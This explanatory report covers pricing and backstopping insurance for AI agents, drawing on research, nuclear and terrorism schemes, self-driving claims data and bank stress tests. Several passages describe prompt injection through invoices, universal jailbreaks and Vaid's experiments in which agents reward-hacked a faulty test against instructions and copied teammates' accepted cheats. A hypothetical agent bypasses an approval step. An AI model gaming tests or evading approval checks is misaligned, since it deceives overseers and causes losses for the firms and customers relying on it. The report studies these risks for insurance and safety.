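Rare failures take far more testing to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that an accident happens at most once in N attempts takes about 3N attempts without an accident. For a rate of one in 100 million payments, 300 million trial payments would cost $30m at ten cents each. Showing the hedged agent's rate of one in a billion would cost $300m. Even then, the tests would be useful only if they included the conditions that cause the accident. Performance tests can therefore replace claims data for the small, frequent losses but not for the $500m one.

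Insurers have traditionally measured exposure by a customer's revenue or size. Trout and colleagues prefer to measure it by how much the customer uses its AI agent, much as some car insurers charge by the mile. Foundation model developers already have much of this information. They could also report whether a customer has switched off a content filter, which tools its agent uses, and how often it takes consequential actions such as sending money. A customer might object to the developer sharing these details with an insurer, but could agree to it in return for a lower premium.

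An insurer would reward particular safeguards through the system term. One test is the "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The payments agent does all three, because it reads strangers' invoices, sees the firm's bank details and sends money. An instruction hidden in an invoice (a prompt injection) could therefore trigger a payment. The hedged version still breaks the rule, but its list of approved suppliers limits where the money can go.

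Insurers could count the same safeguard twice. If they estimated the probability of a loss by testing an AI agent with its spending limit switched on, the estimate would already reflect the limit, and a further discount for it would make the premium too low.

Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to match the premium differences in nuclear insurance (up to about 40%) and cyber insurance (up to 25%). The formula implies a 90% difference between the lean and hedged designs. An insurer would have to trust its estimate of a very rare event to charge premiums that far apart, and the smaller discounts in established markets suggest that insurers seldom do.

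The formula also lacks a term for the tail risk of a single customer. A service that causes a $50,000 loss 100 times a year has an expected loss of $5m, the same as the lean design. An insurer could pay the small losses out of premiums, but it would need a large reserve for the lean design's $500m accident. It would still charge both services the same premium unless one of the adjustments happened to capture the difference.

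### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Insurers could worry less about testing if agents were quickly becoming reliable. Trout and colleagues compared indexes of publicly reported AI incidents and AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are noisy and mix many kinds of harm. Total incidents still roughly quadrupled, so an insurer that charged by company size rather than use would have faced more claims.

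The worst incidents also seem to be getting more costly. Air Canada lost about C$812 over its chatbot's mistake, whereas some recent lawsuits concern deaths. In another, a Minnesota solar company says false statements in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. These lawsuits are demands rather than payments, and they partly reflect wider use of AI and lawyers' growing interest in it.

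Trout and colleagues conclude that capability is improving faster than reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* supports this. It tested 14 models on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found only small improvements in reliability despite large gains in capability. An agent that solves a task once may fail when it tries again, or when someone words the request differently.

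Estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also support this. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person almost five hours, longer than for any earlier model. At an 80% chance of success, the task length was 27 minutes, slightly less than for an OpenAI model released days before.

Models have improved a great deal since the reliability study, which is several model generations old. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) found that the best public models now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. This measures capability, and a 50% success rate doesn't show how an agent behaves once in 100 million payments. The gap the reliability study found may have narrowed, but better average performance alone wouldn't show that.

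### Pricing each run of an agent

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing insurance by the "episode", meaning one customer's use of an agent for one task, rather than by the company or product. Each episode would be priced together with its trace, the log of everything the agent did. They argue that an insurer can't set a price from the model's name alone, because the same command to delete files may be harmless in a test folder and ruinous in a bank's live database.

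The method sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or sending money. It then scores each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The irreversibility score multiplies all the others, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the risk. The overall score combines the average score across actions with the scores of the most dangerous ones.

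Fixed rules turn this score, the customer's assets and the terms of the policy into an expected claim:

L = p × v × (1 − r) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a loss, v discounts it for doubt about whether the agent was responsible, and r is the share the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the policy limit, and E is the average over possible losses. Suppose an episode has a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, with v at 0.8 and r at 10%. With a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit, the insurer would pay at most $50,000, and the expected claim would be $360.

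The premium adds a charge for the worst outcomes:

P = (1 + θ) × E(L) + λ × CVaR95(L)

θ covers costs and profit. CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for it. This supplies the allowance for tail risk that the formula from Trout and colleagues lacks.

In the running example, the lean design has an accident in 1% of years, so the average loss over the worst 5% of years is $100m. For the hedged design, it is $10m. With full cover and θ at zero, the owners' profits depend on λ as follows.

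| Annual profit after the premium | Lean design | Hedged design |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for tail risk (λ = 0) | $5m | $7.5m |
| λ = 0.05 | $0 | $7m |
| λ = 0.3 | −$25m | $4.5m |
| λ = 1 | −$95m | −$2.5m |

A moderate charge for tail risk makes only the lean service unprofitable, while a heavy charge makes the hedged one unprofitable too. CVaR95 also misses some differences between rare accidents. A service with a 5% annual chance of losing $100m has the same expected loss and CVaR95 as the lean design, so it would pay the same premium, although its worst accident is only a fifth as large. An insurer worried about $500m accidents would have to measure losses further into the tail than the worst 5%.

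### What the trace experiments found

Xu and colleagues first tested their prices on 25,000 simulated episodes. When every user of a product paid the same premium, the price differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per episode, compared with $569 when prices were based on the trace and the customer. The uniform premium overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would have good reason to leave, which would raise the uniform premium for those who stayed.

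Much of this improvement follows from how the test works. No insurer has records of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues assumed the size of the losses, using public incidents as a guide. Their rules calculate expected claims from the same trace and customer information used to set the prices, which a uniform premium ignores. Of 300 labels, 295 passed an expert review, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but the review couldn't confirm the dollar amounts.

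The trace score predicted real failures only modestly well. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A neural network trained on the raw logs reached about 68%. Xu and colleagues prefer the simpler score despite its lower accuracy because customers and claims staff can see how it produces a price, and can check and dispute the rules behind it.

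Better pricing didn't change the worst losses, which is the most important result for safety. A premium determines who pays for an accident, and the losses stayed the same because the agents in these experiments took the same actions whatever their owners paid. In a real market, owners might respond to a high premium by choosing a safer agent, but the experiments didn't include that response.

Losses fell only when the system could intervene before an action took effect, by asking a person to review it, confining it to a test environment or stopping it. The rule is to intervene when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost. A $20 review that halves a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 loss saves $25 on average, so it's worth doing. If the loss would be only $20,000, the review saves $10 on average, which is less than it costs, so the agent should go ahead without it.

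On 1,000 real coding traces, this rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,100. It required intervention in 18.8% of episodes, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that achieved the same reduction.

Xu and colleagues used real traces from agents that had already finished their work, but the losses and interventions were hypothetical. They calculated what would have happened under the rule by multiplying each expected loss by an assumed effect of intervening. The 72% figure therefore depends on how well reviewers would do in practice, and tired staff who approve everything would prevent much less. Results from coding tasks are also weak evidence about a payments agent, for which the possible losses are larger.

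Accurate prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With λ at 0.3, charging for tail risk raised how often premiums covered the year's claims and costs from 1.7% to 23.8% of cases. With λ at 1, it rose from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover at those prices. Interventions eased this conflict between solvency and demand. At the higher charge, they raised the share of simulated episodes worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5%, because preventing a severe loss saved more than the reviews cost.

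### Why insurers favour narrow agents

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an insurer has enough data to gain from trace-based prices. With n past episodes, the improvement over a uniform price is, with high probability, at least

Δ − C × B² × R² × √((d log n + log(1/δ)) / n)

Δ is the improvement the insurer would get with unlimited data. The rest is the error from limited data, which grows with d, the number of features needed to describe a trace, and shrinks as n rises. B is the largest possible loss, R limits the size of the features, C is a constant, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

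The number of past episodes the insurer needs is proportional to d, ignoring a slowly changing factor. For an agent with a defined role, d is at most the number of features per step multiplied by the maximum number of steps. An agent with 20 features per step and at most 50 steps has a d of at most 1,000. With 200 features and 500 steps, d could be 100,000, so the insurer might need 100 times as many episodes. For a general-purpose agent that can use any tool for any task, d has no fixed limit.

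The theorem gives conditions under which pricing will work. It doesn't prove that pricing insurance for a general-purpose agent is impossible, since a model might find a simple pattern in the agent's complicated traces. Xu and colleagues answer that an insurance contract also needs a boundary that both sides can check. A customer has to know which activities the policy covers, and a claims adjuster has to see why a run fell into a particular risk category.

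The theorem is hard to apply to severe accidents, even for narrow agents. The number of episodes needed rises with the fourth power of B, so doubling the largest possible loss would, all else equal, require 16 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent, which isn't true when one faulty model causes many losses.

Designs that are easy to assess are often more robust too. Payment caps, approved suppliers and delays set clear boundaries for insurers, which makes insurance for the hedged agent easier to price. They also serve the public's interest in safety by limiting the damage the agent can do.

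Discounts can also fail to match reductions in risk. Suppose the payments firm could get the hedged design's low risk by training a better model for $1m a year, instead of adding $2m worth of visible safeguards. If the insurer can verify only the safeguards, its discount goes to the more expensive method. Now suppose a certificate costs $0.2m and earns a 25% discount on a $5m premium, but has no effect on the chance of an accident. The lean firm would save a net $1.05m a year by buying it.

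Insurers lose money if they keep giving such discounts, so they should eventually learn which certificates to ignore. That may take a year or two when losses are frequent, but an unjustified discount could last for decades if the accident it covers happens once a century. Insurers will therefore probably reward checkable limits on what an agent can do before they reward better judgment by the model.

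### What self-driving cars show

Self-driving cars are the best test case for AI insurance because insurers have real claims data on a system that acts without a person. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. These cars have a narrow role, insurers can measure exposure in miles, and decades of claims against human drivers provide a comparison.

In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the insurer Swiss Re and at Waymo studied 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. Human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so the reductions were 88% and 92%. Compared with newer human-driven cars that had driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

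The two companies produced the study, and Waymo benefits commercially from the result. Liability claims are still better evidence than a company's own crash reports, because other people have a financial reason to file them. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although with only two injury claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate for miles driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Lemonade uses data from the car to tell which miles the system drove. Trout and colleagues recommend this kind of usage-based pricing for AI agents.

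The Lemonade discount is weaker evidence of safety than the Waymo study. Lemonade relies partly on Tesla's data and could be pricing low to attract customers. Tesla's system also requires a person to supervise it. Drivers may use it more on easy roads and take over when a situation looks dangerous, so the miles it drives could be safer for reasons unrelated to the software.

Neither example shows that insurance made the cars safer. Waymo builds its system, runs the taxis and is responsible for their accidents, and it could lose its permits after a serious crash. In 2023, a taxi from its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. The threat of losing its permits probably mattered more to Waymo than its premiums did.

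The claims data are also strongest for common accidents. American drivers cause roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.3 per 25.3 million miles, so a record with no deaths over that distance would be unremarkable for human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

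A large taxi fleet can cover that distance in a few years. Payments services would gather evidence about their worst accident far more slowly. By the same calculation, showing that the hedged design's annual risk is no more than 0.1% would take 3,000 years of operation without the accident, or 30 years for 100 identical services. Their developers would have replaced the software many times by then.

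## What if many AI systems fail at once?

An insurer that covers 100 identical payments services will gather evidence about rare accidents sooner than one that covers a single service. But one fault could produce 100 claims in the same week. The insurer can't see this accumulation risk by inspecting its customers one at a time, because the risk depends on what they have in common.

### Why insurers need separate losses

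Suppose an insurer sells 100 equal policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year, so it pays one claim a year on average. If the failures are independent, five or more claims occur in only about one year in 300. Funds for four claims are therefore enough in more than 99.5% of years, which meets the standard in European rules. If one shared fault triggers all the failures instead, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes 100 claims in the other. The average is still one claim a year, but the insurer now needs funds for 100 claims to meet the same standard.

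If each policy covers the full $500m harm of the lean design, premiums that match expected claims bring in $500m a year in both cases, and investors must supply the rest of the funds. The table assumes that investors want an annual return 10 percentage points above that of safe assets.

| 100 policies of $500m, each with a 1% annual chance of a claim | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
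| Average claims per year | 1 | 1 |
| Claims to prepare for (99.5% standard) | 4 | 100 |
| Funds needed | $2bn | $50bn |
| Annual cost of investors' money | $150m | $4.95bn |
| Annual cost per customer, on top of expected claims | $1.5m | $49.5m |

If the systems share a fault, the cost of investors' capital alone is about five times what the lean service earns. No payments firm could afford the policy, even though the expected loss is unchanged.

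An insurer can also meet the 99.5% standard without holding any extra funds for a shared fault. Suppose each customer has a 0.9% chance each year of failing on its own and a 0.1% chance of failing with everyone else. Funds for four claims would be enough to meet the standard because the shared fault occurs less than once in 200 years, but the insurer would face 100 claims when it did occur.

Xu and colleagues express the general result with a "common shock", an event that hits every customer at once. A customer's loss in a given year is

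Y = (1 − Z) × O + Z × J

where Z is 1 if the common shock happens and 0 if it doesn't, O is the customer's loss in an ordinary year, and J is its loss in a year with the shock. If q is the chance of the shock, then as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q) × (mean of J − mean of O)²

Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. The formula for this part of the risk doesn't include the number of customers, so selling more policies can't reduce it. Suppose an ordinary year costs $5m per customer on average, and a shock with a 1% chance of happening each year costs each customer $500m. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) then never falls below about $49m per customer. Going from 100 to 10,000 customers lowers it only from $49.5m to $49.3m, whereas it would fall from $5m to $0.5m if losses were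 independent.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a fleet of agents built on one foundation model. Its numbers are illustrative, so how much AI risk is actually shared still has to be measured.

### Shared models

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 80% of the market for foundation models. A change to one model can alter the behaviour of thousands of products at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, but withdrew the update a week later because the model flattered users and could reinforce their delusions. Retiring a popular model also forces many customers to switch to a new one at the same time.

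Most companies that build AI products keep a backup model from another developer. This helps when the main model stops responding, but less when it keeps running and makes bad decisions, because staff may not realise that they should switch and the backup may make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing results from hundreds of models to test whether different models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, as were more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

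The same researchers simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, since many employers should turn down a poorly qualified applicant, but it shows that 20 separate decisions can give applicants little protection against being rejected everywhere.

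Later studies disagree about how much it helps to use models from a second developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when leading models judged other models' answers, the errors of judges from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks on which a group of other models averaged 0.90.

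Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will both fail hard questions and pass easy ones, so a measure that ignores difficulty will exaggerate their dependence. Forecasts raise a similar problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but any two forecasters will err in the same direction when an event surprises both.

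An insurer can misjudge its worst possible loss even if it has accurate correlations for every pair of agents. Suppose three agents each fail on half of all tasks, and any two fail together on a quarter of them, as they would if they were independent. All three might fail together on a quarter of tasks, or never. The correlations are the same in both cases, but only in the first would the insurer face losses from all three at once.

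*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that, in tests of 67 models from 21 providers, all 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems. That is about 2.5 times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The result rests on 17 problems, and a few wrong answer keys among them would look like shared failures. The direction of the error still matters, because an insurer that relied on these correlations would underestimate shared failures and hold too little money.

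All these studies use test questions or forecasts, so their results can't be used to set q in the variance formula. Two agents that miss the same maths problem may respond differently to a forged invoice. Still, the results are a reason to test a backup model on the tasks that could cause a claim before relying on it for protection.

### Shared suppliers

Agents that use different models can still depend on the same supplier. According to Trout and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Researchers discovered a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed customer records. A fault in a payment platform, or in a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, could also affect firms that use different models.

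Cloud outages are more familiar to insurers, who have modelled them for years as part of cyber insurance. Outages are also easy to detect, because the service stops. A flawed tool that keeps sending payments may do more damage before anybody notices.

*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns insurers that buying their own tools from several vendors doesn't spread the risk if all the tools run on one foundation model. If many insurers used the same model to assess customers, they could all undercharge for the same danger.

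Courts can also create shared losses. An appeal ruling that widened liability for AI would immediately raise the expected claims against every insured developer or deployer, however different their systems. In the 1980s, unexpected changes in the law helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse.

### Failures that spread between agents

Agents that share a model or supplier can all fail from the same cause. A failure can also spread from one agent to others through messages or shared work, which is called contagion. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads between agents this way. The agents were given programming tasks that included a faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code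 specifically to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the team's records still cheated.

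Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256 and made one agent in each network cheat in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30% without warnings.

The most important result for an insurer is that the same model, with the same instructions, behaved differently once it could see other agents' work. A test of a single payments agent could miss this change. For example, if one agent found a way round the approval step and a shared log recorded the payment as successful, other agents might copy the workaround.

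On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials, so mixing models might stop some cheats from spreading. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, which suggests that no developer's models reliably resist copying. All the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results can't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

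Each shared cause calls for a different precaution. A second model can reduce dependence on the first, and a second cloud company protects against an outage. Contagion calls for barriers between agents, such as separate records and limits on which messages an agent can act on. Trout and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers to isolate groups of agents that behave strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading. They estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures that arise when many agents interact.

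### Sound firms in a fragile market

Each firm can make a sensible choice and still add to the risk of many failing at once. Suppose 100 payments firms, all with the hedged design, can use a popular model with a 0.1% annual chance of causing the $500m accident. They could instead spread evenly over ten less reliable models, each with a 0.2% annual chance. Any firm that looks only at its own accident rate will choose the popular model.

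If every accident costs $500m, society should also prefer the popular model, because expected harm is $50m a year with it and $100m with the ten others. But a company with a frozen account can often borrow or pay through another service, unless every service has failed. If a simultaneous failure of all 100 firms costs three times as much per firm, the popular model's expected harm rises to $150m a year, and the less reliable mixture becomes better for society.

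*Monoculture Robust Learning* gives the origin of this argument.

According to that 2026 paper, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared decision rule can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off than several independent but less accurate rules would.

Strict liability only partly corrects the problem. A firm that uses the popular model would pay for its own victims' larger losses, but not for the losses its failure adds for the other 99 firms' victims, who have one fewer service to turn to. Testing the firm's own system wouldn't reveal those added losses, because they depend on how many other firms chose the same model.

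### What premiums charge for now

No insurer is publicly known to charge a customer more for relying on a popular model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) used public documents to compare 55 threats with 26 types of insurance product and exclusion. It found no product that covers the losses when one model's failure affects many insurers' customers. CSIS concludes that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly.

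Insurers mostly control the risk of many AI systems failing at once, called accumulation risk, with exclusions and with coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The pricing formula from Trout and colleagues includes a term for this risk, but they say that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same model, cloud company or tool. Without those figures, an insurer has little basis for deciding how much to charge for the risk. The researchers think the risk is still low enough for exclusions to manage, but they expect that to change as companies depend more on agents.

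If a firm can't pay for the harm, an insurance exclusion gives it no reason to avoid the popular model. Supervisors could instead require firms that share a model to hold extra capital, but the incentive would then come from regulation rather than from insurance prices.

### The nuclear scheme

Trout and colleagues expect that private insurers could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. For larger losses, the most common model is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed American nuclear liability since 1957. The Act provides two layers of funding, and Congress decides what to do about losses that exceed both.

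Reactor owners first buy $500m of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158m per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress. With 95 reactors, this second layer provides about $15bn. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total for both layers to more than $16bn, the figure in the federal nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay at most $24.7m per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for anything more, and the law doesn't specify where that money would come from.

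The first layer gives each owner a direct reason to be careful, because the insurer inspects plants and adjusts premiums. The second layer works mainly through pressure from other owners. Suppose 100 payments firms agreed to share the cost of any $500m accident equally. A lean firm that added the hedge would save only $45,000 a year in expected payments, far less than the $2m cost. The other 99 firms would together save about $4.5m a year, so they would have good reason to insist on the hedge, but each would gain too little to police the firm alone. They would need a joint inspector with real power, like the one that nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island.

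The scheme is harder to copy for AI because it relies on the operators of the other reactors being able to pay. If a shared model caused the accident, the firms that owed the money would be the ones that had just failed. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so five developers paying $158m each would raise only $790m.

Owners owe nothing above the cap, so although they could still lose the plant and their licence, liability gives them no further reason to prevent an even larger accident. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that critics therefore call the cap a subsidy, while supporters say it gives victims more certain and perhaps faster compensation than ordinary lawsuits. No American nuclear accident has yet exceeded the first layer, so the rest of the scheme is untested. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar layered scheme for AI and introduce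 it in stages.

### An industry mutual

Trout's proposed mutual for AI developers would collect premiums before an accident, whereas the second layer of nuclear coverage collects money afterwards. The mutual's members would lose their own money if one of them caused a disaster, so as a group they would keep a strong incentive to prevent it. Each member would keep such an incentive only if the mutual based that member's premium on its own risk or could require safeguards. For that reason, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates the arrangement's moral hazard as moderate.

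However, a mutual concentrates the risk that many members suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues describe "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past the safeguards of many companies' models. Such an attack could affect every member, leaving none to pay for the others' losses. The mutual would therefore need outside reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), which would have to hold funds for the same joint loss.

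### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also pass the risk to investors, as Reti and Weil propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them interest each year. If a specified disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation. Because the company would hold the full amount from the start, it could pay even if the developer were bankrupt.

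Reti and Weil estimate that a developer would pay 10–14% of the bond's value a year to cover a risk with an expected annual loss of 2%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the bonds could provide $350m to $500m of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years, which is still far less than the nuclear scheme provides.

The bond doesn't make a developer careful, since investors bear the loss. Reti and Weil would therefore tie the interest rate to an independent index of each developer's safety. By their pricing method, a $500m bond would cost the lean payments firm $25m to $35m a year and the hedged firm $2.5m to $3.5m. Only the hedged firm could afford its bond. But if investors couldn't tell the designs apart and charged both firms $25m a year, both services would close.

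The choice of what triggers payment also affects incentives. Waiting for a court judgment would match the payment closely to the loss but could take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised computing resources, would be faster, but the payment might not match the harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes over who was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be safer than its rivals.

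Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes seldom move the stock market. An AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors would want a higher return or would have to bet against those shares. Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds didn't sell, that would be a warning that the risk is higher than developers assume. It could equally mean that investors don't know how to judge the risk. Trout and colleagues stress that somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk, and note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

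### Government backstops

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 show what can happen when insurers discover a shared risk that they haven't priced. Trout and colleagues put the property losses at about $42bn in 2026 dollars. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded aircraft and halted large construction projects. Congress responded with a federal programme that shares terrorism losses with insurers, and private cover returned.

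The programme solved the shortage, but Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. In the running example, suppose private insurers covered the first $100m of an accident at a price based on risk, and the government covered the other $400m for free. The lean firm would earn $9m a year and the hedged firm $7.9m, so the guarantee would favour the lean design. If the government also charged a price based on risk, the lean firm would pay it $4m and the hedged firm $0.4m. The hedged firm would then earn more again, $7.5m against $5m.

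A guarantee would also give members of a mutual less reason to police one another, because taxpayers would cover the largest losses. Investors in a bond would care less about the developer's safety if they expected a rescue. Refusing to legislate a guarantee doesn't fully avoid this, because companies may expect the government to help after a disaster anyway. Trout and colleagues argue that an explicit promise at least lets the government demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private assessor could produce.

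The government would face the same pricing problem as a private insurer. It can borrow enough to survive a very bad year, but borrowing doesn't help it distinguish a lean design from a hedged one.

### What no payment can cover

Money can compensate a company for a frozen account because the rest of the economy still produces what the company needs to buy. If a failure shut down electricity and food distribution across a country, government payments to everyone wouldn't restore either. Compensation can support the families of people who die, but it can't bring the dead back. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

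Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring related, smaller disasters could still reduce the risk of extinction. Like punitive damages for near misses, this works only if the precautions that prevent the smaller disasters also prevent extinction.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger claim, that in their model only measures taken beforehand, not monitoring or later repair, can reduce the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Much of that result follows from their assumption that no review can stop the irreversible action in time. A designer can sometimes make time for review, as the hedged payments agent's one-day delay does. If a government wanted such safeguards against harm that money can't repair, it would have to require them before companies used the system, no matter how much those companies could pay afterwards.

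## Did bank stress tests and capital rules make resilience pay?

The largest American banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, and the amount depends partly on how much each bank would lose in the hypothetical recession used in its stress test. Shareholders want a higher return than depositors and other lenders do, so a bank that would lose more should have higher costs, even in years without a recession.

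### From an emergency measure to an annual test

In early 2009, investors no longer believed what large American banks said about their losses. The banks owned complicated investments tied to failing mortgages, and many couldn't say convincingly how exposed they were. Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, worked at the Treasury at the time. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he recalls that investors assumed the worst and drove down bank share prices, which made it harder for the banks to raise money.

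The Federal Reserve responded by testing 19 institutions against a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected. Daniel Tarullo, who later oversaw bank regulation at the Fed, explains in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024) that each bank first estimated its own losses, and supervisors then checked those estimates against independent benchmarks and set the final figures. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, $75bn in total. Nine raised it from private sources within the six-month deadline. The tenth, the car lender later known as Ally, took government money.

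Bank shares recovered after the stress test results came out in May, and the price of insurance against a bank default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis. But the government had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own, so investors knew that it would cover any shortfall the tests found. The episode is good evidence that a credible test can calm a panic when it is backed by such a promise. It doesn't show whether tests lead banks to choose safer loans, because these banks had made their loans before the tests were planned.

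Congress made the tests annual in 2010. From 2011 the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks if the test showed that the bank would run short of capital. The Fed also began to project most losses with its own models, using detailed data from the banks. From 2014 it no longer let banks assume they would meet the standard by shrinking. One bank can shrink safely, but if all banks cut lending in a recession, they make the recession worse.

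In 2020, the Federal Reserve introduced the present system, which replaced objections to banks' capital plans with a stress capital buffer that varies with each bank's test result. The rules apply to banking groups with at least $100bn of assets, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

### How a test result becomes a yearly cost

The test tracks a bank's capital ratio, which is its common equity (roughly, shareholders' money) divided by its risk-weighted assets. Regulators weight each type of asset by how risky they consider it. In examples from the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), US government bonds count at 0% of their value, most mortgages at 50% and most corporate loans at 100%.

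Each year the Federal Reserve publishes a severe scenario. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Models project each bank's losses and revenues under the scenario over a little more than two years, and the bank's lowest capital ratio in that period determines its result. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708bn across 32 banks. Their combined capital ratio would fall only from 12.8% to 11.2%, because the banks would also keep earning income.

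The buffer follows from a short formula:

Buffer = the larger of (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends) and 2.5%

The full requirement is 4.5% plus the buffer, plus a surcharge for the eight American banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system. If a bank's ratio starts at 12% and falls to 8% in the test, and dividends lower it by another 0.5 percentage points, its buffer is 4.5% and its requirement is 9% before any surcharge. The table compares this bank with one that holds a safer portfolio of the same risk-weighted size.

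| | Riskier portfolio | Safer portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio before the test | 12% | 12% |
| Lowest ratio in the test | 8% | 10% |
| Planned dividends | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Stress capital buffer | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Requirement before surcharges | 9% | 7% |
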